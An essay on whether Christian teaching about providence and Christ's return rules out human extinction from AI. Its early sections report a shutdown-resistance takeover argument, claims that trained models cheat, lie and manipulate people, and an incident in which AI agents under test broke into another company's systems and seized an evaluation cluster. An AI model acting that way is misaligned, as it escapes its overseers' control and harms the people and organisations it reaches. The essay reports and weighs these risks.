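# Divine providence, the promised end and the risk of human extinction from AI

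## Human extinction, providence and the promised end

Divine providence is God's continuing care for and government of the world and its history. Jews, Christians and Muslims have all taught it in some form, and most have also taught that history is moving towards an end that God has appointed. Christians who recite the Nicene Creed, a fourth-century statement of faith that most churches share, profess that Christ "will come again in glory to judge the living and the dead". In the autumn of 2026 several prominent researchers warned that artificial intelligence could kill every human being, possibly within a few years, which would leave no living people to judge if it happened before Christ returned.

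Eschatology is theological teaching about the last things: the end of history, judgment, resurrection and the world to come. The parousia, from a Greek word for arrival or presence, is Christ's return at the end of history.

### How AI could kill everyone

The usual argument does not assume that the machine is malicious. Developers train a system to reach some goal. If the system becomes much more capable than people, and its goal differs from what people want, then people are an obstacle because they might change the goal or shut the system down. *How AI could put humanity at risk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), by Associated Press reporters, recounts the standard illustration, which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave more than twenty years ago. A very capable AI told to make as many paper clips as possible could eventually turn the whole Earth into paper clip factories. By the same reasoning,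 it would resist being shut down, because it could not make paper clips while switched off.

Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, ties this old argument to recent evidence. Christiano helped invent the standard method of training language models on human feedback, later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he writes in a personal capacity. He argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. His main example is the July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took over the cluster running their evaluation.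 In his view, the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome or aim at full control.

People could also use AI to kill on a vast scale, by designing pathogens or provoking a nuclear war. The Associated Press reports that researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, concluded in 2025 that AI could not currently cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have strict safeguards. They added that this might change if governments built AI into the decision chain. In RAND's scenario for an engineered disease, people plan and carry out the attack.

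Sceptics find the more exotic scenarios childish. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on extreme risks, told the reporters that they are science fiction and help the laboratories to recruit. Information Age's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* offers a more substantial objection, that the paper clip story confuses intelligence with power and that planning permissions, courts and protesters would obstruct even the cleverest agent. This objection is stronger against a literal factory covering the planet than against the advantages Christiano expects such systems to have, which include hacking, political persuasion, robots and new weapons.

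### The warnings of late 2026

Public concern reached an earlier peak in 2023, when about 350 technologists signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The theologians Molhoek and Peters (2024), in *Hopes and Hazards of Artificial Intelligence*, took the statement as a call to their own profession. The signatories gave no date or probability, but researchers now give both.

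In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic after four months, saying that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a senior colleague, agreed and put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, had earlier estimated a 10 to 20% chance that AI would cause human extinction in the coming decades. According to Myle's *Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano Converge on Urgent Three-Year Warnings*, by November Hinton was reportedly preparing to tell government leaders in Dublin of a meaningful risk within about three years.

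That same month Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto, in the series named after Hinton. He opened by saying that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He thought the chance of a takeover would be about even if companies built AI as fast as they could, and would stay exceptionally high even with realistic policies. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports his estimate that, without any slowdown, there is a one in three chance that someone will have a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his lower estimate, about 10%, for an actual takeover in the next year. The two estimates are compatible because a system may have the power to seize control without using it.

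None of Christiano's figures is a probability of extinction. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen facing the US military. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as thinking it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition, or soon after it if humans could not keep their environment habitable. Christiano allows that people might survive, but still calls the outcome terrible. The 50% in Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) need not mean even odds that everyone dies either, because the researcher, Nikola Jurkovic, warned of threats to critical infrastructure and livelihoods as well as to survival.

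Experts remain divided. Around 400 scientists, including Hinton, called in October for an international body to oversee advanced AI, but their letter concerned containing systems with hacking skills and reporting incidents. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, did not sign it. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that he attributes the recent incidents to engineering failures. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* summarises a *MIT Technology Review* discussion in which one contributor saw no realistic way for anything like present-day AI to kill everyone. Christiano himself concedes that the numbers are not based on historical precedent or a reliable model. They are the judgments of well-informed people, some of whom have revised theirs sharply within a year or two. The exact figure matters less for theology than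 for policy, because if God has guaranteed that humanity will not die out, a real one-in-a-hundred chance of extinction contradicts the guarantee just as a fifty-fifty chance does.

### Extinction, collapse and subjection

From here on, human extinction means the death of every human being, with no human descendants, before any end brought about by God. The last condition is needed because most Christians expect the present age to close, and the resurrection of the dead would not be extinction. Extinction is human-caused when it results from human action, such as war, engineered disease or uncontrolled AI. An AI that killed everyone against its makers' wishes would count as human-caused extinction, since people built and released it.

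Existential risk includes both extinction and the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Some writers tie that potential to a particular vision of the future. The philosopher Émile Torres (2017), following Bostrom, defines existential risks as events that would permanently keep humanity from becoming a "posthuman" civilisation of technologically enhanced beings. A religious reader may not mind losing that prospect, but the broader definition does not require anyone to value it.

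Two other outcomes resemble extinction but differ from it in ways that matter here. In a civilisational collapse, billions might die and states, industry and science might fail, but scattered survivors would carry on. Permanent AI control would be an existential catastrophe even if the population were large and well fed, because people would no longer decide anything important and could never regain the power to do so.

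A promise may cover one of these outcomes and not another. In Genesis, God promises Noah that the seasons will not cease as long as the earth endures, but he does not mention cities, governments or human freedom. If the creed requires only that someone be alive at Christ's return, a few thousand survivors would be enough. So a Christian could be certain that humanity will never die out and still have as much reason as anyone to fear the takeover that Christiano describes. Ruling that out would take a stronger promise, perhaps that the church will always be free to worship or that human beings will keep their rule over the earth.

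### How God governs

Christians look to scripture and tradition to decide whether such promises exist, and they have drawn on the doctrine of providence to explain, in several ways, how God would keep them. In *Providence*, the theologian David Fergusson describes the doctrine as concerning God's benevolent oversight, provision and purpose in nature, in history and in each individual life. Protestant theologians of the seventeenth century divided it into three parts, holding that God keeps the world in being, works in and through what creatures do, and directs the whole towards the end he intends.

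In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas gave classic form to the idea that God works through secondary causes, created agents and things whose own actions bring about his purposes. When a hand cuts bread with a knife, both the hand and the knife do the cutting, the hand at a higher level. If God preserves humanity from AI in this way, he does so through people who find the flaws in a model, negotiate a treaty or refuse to release a dangerous system. But an engineer who makes a fatal mistake is a secondary cause too, so the account by itself does not settle which of them will prevail.

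Huldrych Zwingli and John Calvin, leaders of the sixteenth-century Reformation in Switzerland, kept the language of secondary causes but stressed that God determines every event. Zwingli thought that admitting any randomness outside God's rule in effect denied God. Calvin left no room for luck, and held that God foresees what will happen because he has willed it. He still blamed evil on the creature, and compared it to a corpse that rots in the sun, where the stench comes from the corpse and not the sun. On this view, if humanity destroyed itself, it would do so within God's decree, and if God had decreed its survival, it could not fail to survive. Calvin also insisted that people have no direct access to God's secret counsel, so believing that God controls everything gives no comfort about extinction unless God has also revealed what he has decided.

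Eastern Orthodox theologians have drawn a firmer line between what God wills and what he only permits. In their view, people make their own choices and God overrules the outcomes. Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century Spanish Jesuit, tried to reconcile God's full control with human free choice. He proposed that God knows what every free creature would do in any circumstances, and created the world in which those choices lead where he intends. A follower of Molina could say that God chose a world in which AI developers freely stop in time to prevent extinction. Critics answer that there is nothing to know about a free choice until someone makes it.

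Open theists, a recent movement mainly among evangelical Protestants, accept that criticism and its consequences. They hold that some of the future is undecided, even for God, who influences, cooperates and improvises. The philosopher J. R. Lucas compared God to a Persian carpet maker who works his young apprentices' mistakes into a new design. Fergusson notes that critics worry such a limited God might be unable to achieve his purposes. Human-caused extinction seems to be the hardest case for this view, because no people would remain for God to work with. Most open theists still believe strongly in God's power to act and in the final resurrection, so in their view he could intervene before the end or restore the dead after it.

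Fergusson also describes how Christians became less confident that they could see God's purposes in history. Victorian preachers saw them in the spread of empire and trade, but the First World War made that confidence hard to sustain. The Swiss theologian Karl Barth still taught that God rules everything, but he named few visible signs of it: the survival of scripture, the Jewish people and the church, and the limits that birth and death set on each life. Human extinction would remove the first three from the earth.

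### The millennium

Christians also differ over the order of the last events, and much of the disagreement is over how to read a passage in the Book of Revelation about Christ reigning for a thousand years. Premillennialists expect Christ to return before the thousand years, usually after a period of disaster and persecution, and then to reign on earth. Postmillennialists expect the gospel to transform the world and bring a long age of peace and faith before Christ returns. Amillennialists read the thousand years as a symbol of Christ's present reign, and expect him to return once, at the end of this age, for the resurrection and judgment.

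All three expectations normally include people being alive at Christ's return, but they differ over how much catastrophe may come before it. A postmillennialist who expects centuries of Christian flourishing has reason to doubt that civilisation will collapse soon, while a premillennialist may take mass death as a sign that the end is near.

### An unthinkable idea?

Torres argued in 2017 that Christian and Islamic doctrine is incompatible with the possibility of human extinction. Both religions teach that every person has an immortal soul and that God will raise the dead and, on the most common interpretations, divide them between eternal heaven and hell. Torres cited a 2009 survey by Bruce Tonn of the University of Tennessee, which found that Christians overwhelmingly did not believe humans would become extinct. Torres then predicted that believers would worry less about preventing extinction.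 But even if souls are immortal and the dead will be raised, it does not follow that the last living human cannot die before God brings history to a close.

Torres and the intellectual historian Thomas Moynihan have since written histories that develop this point. Moynihan's *X-Risk* (2020) distinguishes apocalypse, in which history fulfils its meaning, from extinction, which leaves nobody for whom anything could have meaning. He argues that people had to discover the idea of extinction, and did so largely from the Enlightenment onwards. In *Human Extinction* (2023) Torres contends that from the rise of Christianity until the nineteenth century almost nobody in the West took the prospect of extinction seriously, because people believed that humanity was indestructible and that the end would be God's act. This changed in the 1850s, when physicists worked out that the Earth must one day become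 uninhabitable, while religious belief was losing its hold on educated people.

Historians of science broadly accept that many eighteenth-century naturalists resisted the idea that any species could vanish from a well-ordered creation. Thomas Jefferson, for example, hoped that explorers would find living mammoths. The claim about humanity is harder to prove. It rests heavily on the lack of discussion of human extinction in the surviving writings of educated Europeans, which is evidence that few people discussed it but not that their faith was the reason. There are also early exceptions, such as Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville's novel about the last fertile couple on a dying Earth, published in 1805, after his death. Grainville, a former priest, set it inside the Christian story, with Adam returning to see that the end takes place. A weaker version of the thesis seems safe: Christian belief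 made it natural to think of the end of humanity as something God would do, and strange to think of it as an accident.

### Three answers

Much Christian writing about AI does not address the conflict. A 2026 essay from The Gospel Coalition, an American evangelical network, cites Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20%, then discusses what creation, the fall and redemption teach about the difference between people and language models. Its author does not ask whether the estimate is compatible with God's promises.

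Those who do ask reach one of three positions. Some hold the guarantee view, that God has promised humanity will not die out before the appointed end, and conclude that extinction is no concern of ours. Tim Walberg, a Republican congressman and former pastor, reasoned in much this way about climate change when he told constituents that if it is a real problem, God will "take care of it". Others share the guarantee view but reject the conclusion. They say that God may keep his promise through people who work to prevent disaster, and that a promise of survival does not excuse anyone from protecting the billions who could die in a disaster short of extinction. A third group holds the possibility view, that faith in providence does not rule out humanity destroying itself. For them the warnings about AI may be true, and believers have to explain how a faithful God could allow extinction.

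## The argument that God's promises rule out human extinction

Defenders of the guarantee view rest their case almost entirely on scripture. A Catholic priest studying for a doctorate at Durham University posted an essay, *Called to Share the Father's Love for Humanity's Future*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. He urged the church to take seriously the possibility that humanity might destroy itself. A reader who had grown up Catholic and left the faith replied with one of the clearest statements of the guarantee view, arguing that no Christian could accept this possibility because the creeds promise a judgment of the living as well as the dead.

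### From Christ's return to humanity's survival

In full, the argument has four steps:

1. Christ will return at the end of history.
2. When he returns, he will find living people on earth.
3. If humanity had died out before then, there would be no living people for him to find.
4. So humanity will not die out before Christ returns.

The third step assumes that God will not create new people or raise the dead between an extinction and Christ's return. Most Christians would accept this, since they expect the resurrection to come with the return or after it. The conclusion then covers every cause of extinction, including asteroids, viruses and AI. Someone who knows that a woman died at ninety knows that her operation at forty did not kill her. In the same way, a believer who is certain of the first two steps must conclude that AI will not kill everyone before Christ returns, however alarming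 the technical evidence looks.

The priest replied that Christians already believe a person can fail to reach the salvation God wants for them, so perhaps the species can fail too. The reader thought the two cases differed. Jesus teaches in his parables that some individuals will be lost, and theologians must explain how that fits with God's care. Scripture contains no such teaching about humanity dying out, and much that points the other way. The closest parallel the reader found to humanity's survival was Judas's betrayal, which Jesus foretold. Theologians have long puzzled over how Judas could have been free, but they do not doubt that the betrayal would happen.

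The reader's reply assumes that the prophecies do not depend on how people respond, which some theologians dispute. It also assumes that the biblical writers promised that people would still be alive at the end. Christians cite about ten passages for this, some much stronger than others.

### Promises about a flood

In Genesis 8:21-22, after the flood, God resolves never again to destroy every living creature "as I have done", and declares that seedtime and harvest will continue while the earth lasts. Defenders of the guarantee view point out that God does not mention water here, which they take to mean that the promise covers more than floods. They add that later wickedness cannot cancel the promise, because God makes it knowing that human hearts are evil from childhood. They also argue that a harvest suggests someone will be there to gather it. The best counter-reading is that God promises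 only that he will not destroy all life himself, and does not promise to stop people from doing it.

In Genesis 9:8-17 God makes a covenant with Noah, promising that no flood will again destroy all flesh. He calls the covenant everlasting and extends it to Noah's descendants for all generations, which seems to require that there be descendants. But the promise covers only floods, so human extinction by another cause, such as a virus, would not break it. God also makes the covenant with every animal that came out of the ark, and few Christians think that the extinction of so many species since then has broken it. Rabbinic commentators, too, asked whether God's oath not to send another flood still allowed him to destroy the world by fire.

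In Isaiah 54:9, God recalls his oath to Noah that the waters would not cover the earth again, and he swears in the same way not to be angry with Zion, meaning Jerusalem and its people. A defender of the argument can say that God treats the earlier oath as a model of certainty, and that he adds a few verses later that no weapon made against Zion will succeed. But God is comforting a city that the Babylonians had ruined, and he describes the oath to Noah as one about water. The Romans destroyed Jerusalem again in AD 70, so Christians rarely take the words about weapons as a promise of physical safety.

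In Isaiah 45:18, unlike in the Noah story, God names no danger. He says he did not create the earth to be empty, but "formed it to be inhabited". If God always achieves his purposes, as he declares in the next chapter, human extinction would seem to defeat that purpose. This is a better argument than any from the Noah story, but God is explaining why he made the earth, not how long people will live on it. Humans have already inhabited it for about three hundred thousand years, and Christians who expect God to replace the present earth accept that its purpose can be completed.

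Even on a generous reading, the Noah passages rule out only another flood, or at most any destruction that God himself carries out. A pandemic engineered by an AI would be neither. To rule out every means of extinction, a believer needs a promise that people will be alive at the end.

### Promises about the end

In Matthew 24:22 Jesus describes a time of distress so severe that "no flesh" would survive if God did not cut it short, and says that God will do so for the sake of his chosen people. This passage fits the fear of AI most closely, because it describes a danger to all human life and says that God will limit it. Popular writers have used it against secular ideas of extinction for some time. After the journalist Alan Weisman published *The World Without Us* (2007), a book about how cities would decay if people vanished, the pastor Randall Stiver replied in the United Church of God's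 *Earth, An Un-Peopled Planet?* He granted that people have the power to depopulate the planet, but cited this verse to show that God will not let them.

Many interpreters think Jesus was talking about the Roman siege of Jerusalem. He tells people in Judaea to flee to the mountains, hopes they will not have to flee in winter or on a Sabbath, and says his own generation will live to see these things. On that reading, "no flesh" means nobody in the besieged country. Defenders of the argument reply that he calls the distress worse than any since the world began, and goes on to speak of the Son of Man coming on the clouds. Some commentators think he meant both events. Even if he meant only the last days, he expected the distress to come close to killing everyone before God intervened.

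Paul wrote 1 Thessalonians 4:15-17 to converts who feared that friends who had died would miss Christ's return. He tells them that the dead will rise first, and that "we who are alive, who are left" will then join them in the air. Defenders of the argument infer that some people must still be alive when Christ returns. On another reading, Paul was consoling the bereaved and assumed that some people would be alive because he seems to have expected the return soon, perhaps in his own lifetime, though he died before it happened. Defenders can fairly reply that Paul presents the teaching as a word from the Lord, and that "we" can mean whichever believers are living at the time.

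Paul is even plainer in 1 Corinthians 15:51: "We shall not all sleep, but we shall all be changed." By sleep he means death, so he is saying that some people will never die. Pathway Learning's *Knowing the Spirit as Future Restorer*, a modern course on the creed, likewise teaches that believers who are alive at the return will receive glorified bodies along with the risen dead. However, the wording varies between manuscripts. Some early Greek copies say that we shall all sleep but not all be changed, and the Latin Bible that Western Christians used for a thousand years has "we shall all rise". Nearly all modern editors prefer the familiar wording, partly because it explains how the others could have arisen. After Paul and his readers had died, a scribe might well have altered a sentence that seemed to promise that some of them would not die.

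Two promises about the church add some support. In Matthew 16:18 Jesus says that the gates of Hades will not prevail against it, and in Matthew 28:20 he tells the disciples that he is with them "to the end of the age". The former Catholic on the forum cited the first promise to show that the church must still be there when Christ returns. Catholics have an especially strong reason to agree, because their church teaches that it will last on earth until the end. But Hades is the realm of the dead, and Jesus may mean that death cannot keep hold of his followers. If so, he could keep this promise by raising them, even if they had all died. The second promise would be odd if no disciples were left, but Jesus does not say that there always will be some.

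### "The living and the dead"

The creeds are the most familiar evidence, but they add less than they seem to, because their phrase "the living and the dead" comes from the New Testament, where Peter uses it in Acts 10:42. Its obvious meaning is that Christ will judge those he finds alive and those who have already died. In the *Enchiridion*, his early fifth-century handbook on the faith, Augustine also allowed that the living could be the righteous and the dead the unrighteous. The Holy See's *Catechism of the Catholic Church* opens its discussion of the clause with Romans 14:9, where Paul says that Christ died and lived again to be Lord of both the dead and the living. Paul means everyone there, whatever their condition, and is not saying who will be alive on a particular day.

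Some Western theologians went further and held that everybody must die. *Life Everlasting*, a modern work by the French Dominican Garrigou-Lagrange, explains the clause by way of the Athanasian Creed, an old Latin statement of faith, which has all people rising with their bodies at Christ's coming. In the strict sense, only someone who has died can rise. Augustine thought that believers alive at the return might die and rise again in the moment they were caught up to meet Christ, and Aquinas judged it the safer opinion that everyone would die first. But both took it for granted that Christ would find people alive when he came. That agreement among theologians who disputed so much else is better evidence for the second step of the argument than the words of the creed alone.

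### The texts on the other side

In Luke 18:8 Jesus asks whether the Son of Man, when he comes, will find faith on earth. The question makes most sense if there are still people on earth who might or might not have faith, so it gives little support to a Christian who takes it to leave open whether humanity will destroy itself. It raises more doubt about the promise that the church will last, but even there it is weak evidence, because Jesus has just told a parable urging his hearers to keep praying, and he asks the question to challenge them to do so.

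The third chapter of 2 Peter is a stronger objection to the argument from Noah. The author recalls that the ancient world perished by water, then says that the present heavens and earth await fire. Evidently he did not think that the promise to Noah protected the earth from every kind of destruction. After 1945 some readers took the chapter's description of melting elements for a prophecy of nuclear war. Catholic Answers' *Will Christ Soon Return?*, a booklet from the early nuclear age, rejects this reading because the letter's writer immediately looks forward to new heavens and a new earth, which suggests that the fire is symbolic. Symbolic or not, the fire comes on the day of the Lord, so the passage describes an act of God. The writer also urges his readers to live in a way that hastens that day, which implies that there will be believers alive to wait for it.

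Revelation 20 is the most promising text for those who think nobody need be left alive at the final judgment. John sees "the dead, great and small" standing before the throne. Everyone judged there has come from the sea, from death or from Hades, and he does not mention the living. But a few verses earlier, fire from heaven consumes armies as numerous as the sand of the sea. John therefore imagines a crowded earth shortly before the judgment, and God, not human action, ends those lives. The passage shows that a final judgment could take place with only the dead present, but it gives no reason to expect that humanity will have killed itself first.

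### If Christ returned as humanity was dying

People might bring about their own destruction, and Christ might return at that very moment. Whether God's promises rule out human extinction therefore depends on exactly when he comes.

A few seconds' difference in when Christ returned could matter a great deal to the argument, though it would hardly matter to the people concerned. If he returned while even a handful of people were alive, the promise would hold in every version. Paul's "we who are alive" would describe someone, and some people would never have died. By the definition used here, this would not be extinction, since God would have ended history before the last death. But if Christ came just after the last person had died, the ordinary wording of 1 Corinthians 15:51 would be false. A Christian could then keep the creed only by adopting Augustine's second meaning, or by counting as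 living the people whom Christ had just raised.

The Catholic Answers booklet starts from Pope Pius XII's warning in 1954 that new weapons could destroy all life over vast regions. It rejects the idea that humanity might use them to bring about its own end, saying that "our Christian religion forbids us to believe it". It argues from Acts 1:7 that the Father has fixed the times by his own authority, so people cannot force him to hold the Last Judgment early.

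This objection is persuasive against anyone who thinks God could be taken by surprise. It has less force if God foresaw what people would do and chose the date accordingly, as a follower of Calvin or Molina could easily say. The human catastrophe and the divine act would then happen on the same day because God had arranged it, without anyone forcing him to act. The priest at Durham raises a different objection, asking what grounds believers have to presume that Christ would come to the rescue at all. The outcome texts give some grounds, since Jesus speaks of God cutting the days short. But anyone who relies on a rescue in the last hour has accepted that God may allow everything that happens before it.

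### Noah in the US Congress

The best-known political use of these passages concerned climate change. On 25 March 2009 a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives met to discuss how the country should adapt to a warmer climate. In his opening remarks, John Shimkus, a Republican from Illinois, noted that clergy were among the witnesses and said he would start with Genesis. He read out God's promise to preserve the seasons and called it the infallible word of God. He then read from Matthew 24, where the angels gather God's chosen people from the four winds, and concluded, "Man will not destroy this earth" (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Preparing for Climate Change*, 2012, official transcript).

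Of the two passages Shimkus used, only the one from Matthew comes near to supporting what he said. The Genesis passage is a promise about what God himself will not do. In Matthew God gathers people from all over the world, so there must be people left to gather, but the verse doesn't rule out their having ruined the climate first. A promise that humanity will survive also had little to do with the hearing, since the chairman had talked of drought, rising seas and falling harvests, and nobody had claimed that warming would kill every human being. Shimkus did not rest his opposition on scripture alone. He also suggested that the planet might have too little carbon in the air, and complained that clean-air laws had closed mines in his state.

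He returned to the subject in November 2010, while seeking to chair the full committee. *God Won't Allow Global Warming*, on the campaign website RootsAction, quotes him telling the news organisation Politico that God had said a flood would not destroy the Earth. That is a fair summary of Genesis 9 and a much narrower claim than the one he had made in Congress. The headline is unfair, because he had said that people would not destroy the Earth, not that they could not warm it. But he offered the promise as a reason for calm in a debate about damage far short of destruction, so the distinction made little practical difference.

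### The same promises applied to AI

No comparable speech about AI has become as well known. The nearest equivalents so far are in church magazines and opinion columns, which mostly cite Matthew 24 instead of Noah.

Life, Hope & Truth's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, published on 9 November 2026, is the closest. In it, Tim Groves, a deacon in the Church of God, a Worldwide Association, imagines an AI authorising a nuclear launch with stolen credentials, thinks it could cause millions of deaths, and expects humanity to come to the brink of extinction. But he says that "the sure word of prophecy" ensures there will be no AI doomsday, because Christ will intervene. He expects human rulers, more than machines, to cause the final crisis. His church and Stiver's United Church of God both descend from the movement that the American broadcaster Herbert W. Armstrong founded, and both reject the doctrine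 of the Trinity, so neither is representative of Christians at large. However, the verse they quote is shared by all Christians, and their reading of it is not unusual.

Joseph Mattera makes a broader case in *AI will not have the final word over humanity*, a September 2026 column in The Christian Post. He also cites the Tower of Babel, where God confused the builders' languages when their ambitions grew too great, as a precedent for God limiting human power. He argues too that no company, government or machine has the moral authority to decide whether the human race should continue. That is surely right, but it does not show that none of them has the ability, since murderers kill without any authority to do so. Mattera allows that people could cause enormous devastation, so his confidence depends on God's promises, not on the argument about authority.

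Dan Wells states the conclusion most simply in *Is AI the end of the world?*, written for the British Christian charity CARE. He says this world will end, but that its end is "not going to come through the medium of AI" because it will come when God the Father decides. This inference is weaker than it looks, because God could decide when history ends and still allow AI to be the means. In the Old Testament, he is willing to use instruments as unpleasant as the Babylonian armies. Wells still wants developers to build in safeguards, since he thinks the danger comes from human sin.

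Compelling Truth's *Should Christians be scared of AI?* offers the encouragement that God has so far kept humanity from destroying itself. This is very weak evidence, because people can only look back on the past if humanity has survived.

Other Christian commentators do not use the argument. Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover*, a British newspaper report from September 2026, collects the views of several Christian scientists, some of whom are doubtful about extinction, but for secular reasons. Gavin Merrifield of the society Christians in Science suspects that AI companies warn of danger when their investments look shaky. The biophysicist David Watts thinks that superintelligent robots would probably split into factions and fight each other, and notes that, unlike people, they would need electricity. In Sweden, the biblical scholar Rikard Roitto, who teaches about AI in Stockholm, told Dagen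 in *Efter apokalyptiska AI-uttalanden* that Christians should neither give way to fear nor dismiss the danger.

*Should we be afraid of AI destroying us in the next decade?* (2026), from the Catholic website Aleteia, urges readers to trust that God is in control of history. It also allows that AI may turn on people and try to erase them, since nobody knows how the world will end. Catholic Answers had earlier taken a much firmer position on nuclear weapons.

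### What a believer can conclude

A Christian who accepts the authority of scripture has good reason to expect people to be alive when Christ returns. Paul says so in 1 Corinthians 15:51, in the wording that editors prefer, and assumes it in 1 Thessalonians. Jesus probably implies it in Matthew 24. Theologians who disagreed about almost every other detail of the last day shared this expectation, and the texts cited against it do not contradict it. The promise to Noah adds almost nothing to the case, so it gives little support to the political arguments that use it and is the wrong passage for believers to rely on for protection against AI.

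Paul was answering questions about the dead, not about the survival of the species, and he may have mentioned the living only because he expected to be one of them. Nobody in the New Testament considers what God would do if people were about to wipe themselves out by accident. The guarantee against extinction is therefore an inference from what the New Testament writers assumed. The inference is strong, but a reader can believe that the Bible never errs and still doubt their own reading of it.

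Even a modest doubt about God's promise matters when the stakes are this high. Suppose a Christian is 90% sure that God has promised there will be people alive at the end, and thinks that without such a promise AI would have a 10% chance of killing everyone. That leaves a 1% chance of extinction, and she would not board an aeroplane with a 1% chance of crashing.

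## Why a promise of survival may still require action

Many Christians who are sure that humanity will not die out before Christ returns also believe that people must work to prevent its extinction. This can seem pointless, since nobody needs to prevent what cannot happen. Ancient philosophers called a similar complaint the Idle Argument. If fate has settled that a sick man will recover, he will recover whether or not he calls a doctor, so he has no reason to call one. According to Cicero, the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus answered that fate may have settled the doctor's visit along with the recovery. Christians often argue in the same way that God's plan may include the human actions that fulfill his promises, and they find support in the story of Paul's shipwreck in Acts 27.

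### Paul's shipwreck

In Acts 27 the apostle Paul is sailing to Rome as a prisoner, on a ship with 276 people aboard. The crew ignore his advice to spend the winter in Crete, and a storm drives them across the Mediterranean for two weeks. When everyone has given up hope, Paul tells them that an angel visited him in the night and promised that he would stand before the emperor and that God would spare everyone sailing with him. Paul says the ship will be lost but nobody will die.

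On the fourteenth night the sailors find the sea getting shallower and drop four anchors. They lower the ship's boat to escape in it, pretending they want to lay more anchors from the bow. Paul warns the centurion that unless the sailors stay with the ship, the others cannot be saved. The soldiers cut the ropes and let the boat fall away. The next day the ship runs aground and breaks up, and everyone reaches land.

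Calvin found the warning strange because it seems to give a few sailors the power to cancel God's promise. In his commentary (CCEL's *Acts 27:21-32*), he answered that when God tells people about his power, he does not mean for them to be idle or ignore a safe way out. He gave the example of King Hezekiah, whom God promised that Jerusalem would survive an Assyrian attack. If Hezekiah had opened the gates to the enemy, Calvin wrote, the prophet Isaiah would at once have cried out that the king was destroying himself and the city. *Matthew Henry's Commentary*, written by an English minister in the early eighteenth century, makes the same point, that God had decided both that the passengers would live and that the sailors would help to save them.

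The argument depends on the difference between promising that something will happen and promising that it will happen whatever anyone does. Paul could be certain that everyone would live and still believe that everyone would die if the sailors left, because he trusted that they would not leave. His warning helped keep them aboard. A soldier who left the ropes uncut because God had promised a rescue would have misunderstood the promise.

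A promise that humanity will survive may likewise come true through the engineers and officials who prevent a disaster. "Without these rules we would all die" can be true even if we will not all die. Thing of Things' *Christians and effective altruism*, a review of an introduction to effective altruism for Christians, quotes the book's claim that we do not know how God will save humanity from extinction, and that he may do it through our actions.

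Henry also weakened the argument by conceding that if the sailors had escaped, God would no doubt have kept his word in some other way. In that case Paul's warning was not strictly true, and Henry accordingly said that Paul spoke as a prudent man and not as a prophet. A believer who agrees with Henry can expect that humanity will survive even if she does nothing, because God will find someone else, so her reason to act must be duty. The Calvinist magazine Tabletalk's study *The Centurion Heeds Paul's Counsel* (2024) acknowledges that the text never explains why Paul thought the passengers would die without the sailors.

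In Matthew 24:22, the verse Christians most often apply to AI, God himself cuts the days short, which sounds more like a promise that holds whatever people do. But a believer would have to be sure of that reading before relying on it, because if she is wrong, her inaction could let the disaster happen.

### Putting God to the test

Jesus refuses to rely on a promise in this way. In Matthew 4 the devil takes him to the top of the temple and tells him to jump, quoting a psalm in which God promises that angels will bear up those who trust him. Jesus does not deny that the promise is genuine, but answers that people must not put God to the test.

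Jumping off a roof creates a danger, whereas most people who neglect AI risk merely fail to prevent one. Aquinas's discussion of tempting God covers both. He cites Augustine's remark that Christ fled and hid from his enemies to teach weak human beings not to tempt God when they should be escaping danger. Aquinas infers that people tempt God when they rely on his help alone and don't do what they could to escape. Henry applied the same idea to the shipwreck, saying that people who claim God's protection without using the means in their power tempt him rather than trust him.

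A Christian who runs an AI laboratory and trusts God to prevent the worst is much like someone about to jump from the temple. Most churchgoers have far less influence, and under Aquinas's rule they need to do only what they can, such as voting or writing to a legislator.

### Red lights and brakes

Stefan Riedener's *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective* (2021) considers the wider objection that a loving and all-powerful God either will not let humanity die out or will allow it only for the best. Riedener replies with an example from road safety. If every road accident accords with God's will, he argues, Christians may find comfort in that and trust that God will reward their care. But they still have to stop at red lights, keep to the speed limit and check their brakes as carefully as everyone else, because people cannot work out from God's unfathomable purposes how they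 should drive. He sees no reason why the risk of human extinction should be different.

*Christianity & Existential Risk*, an essay by David Wohlever Sánchez from Effective Altruism for Christians, argues that if God's control of events made it pointless to prevent extinction, it would also make it pointless to give money to the poor, which the Bible repeatedly tells people to do.

Both replies work well against anyone who reasons from God's control over everything, since he controls traffic and poverty too. They are weaker against the guarantee view, because Christians do not think God has promised to prevent road accidents. Riedener recognises that extinction might be a special case, but doubts that scripture gives much confidence in survival. He even thinks the war in Revelation 20 makes self-destruction a real possibility, although fire from heaven kills the armies there. Acts 27 is more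 helpful to someone who finds the biblical promises more convincing than he does, because in that chapter God has promised survival and people must still act.

### Giving up some control

In *Control or surrender*, Dominic Roser sees a tension between Christian faith and the wish to control outcomes, and he gives several biblical examples. God tells Gideon to go to war with 300 men when 32,000 are available. Jesus holds up the lilies, which do no work, as an example to people who worry about tomorrow. The writer of Psalm 127 says it is useless to work late unless God is building the house.

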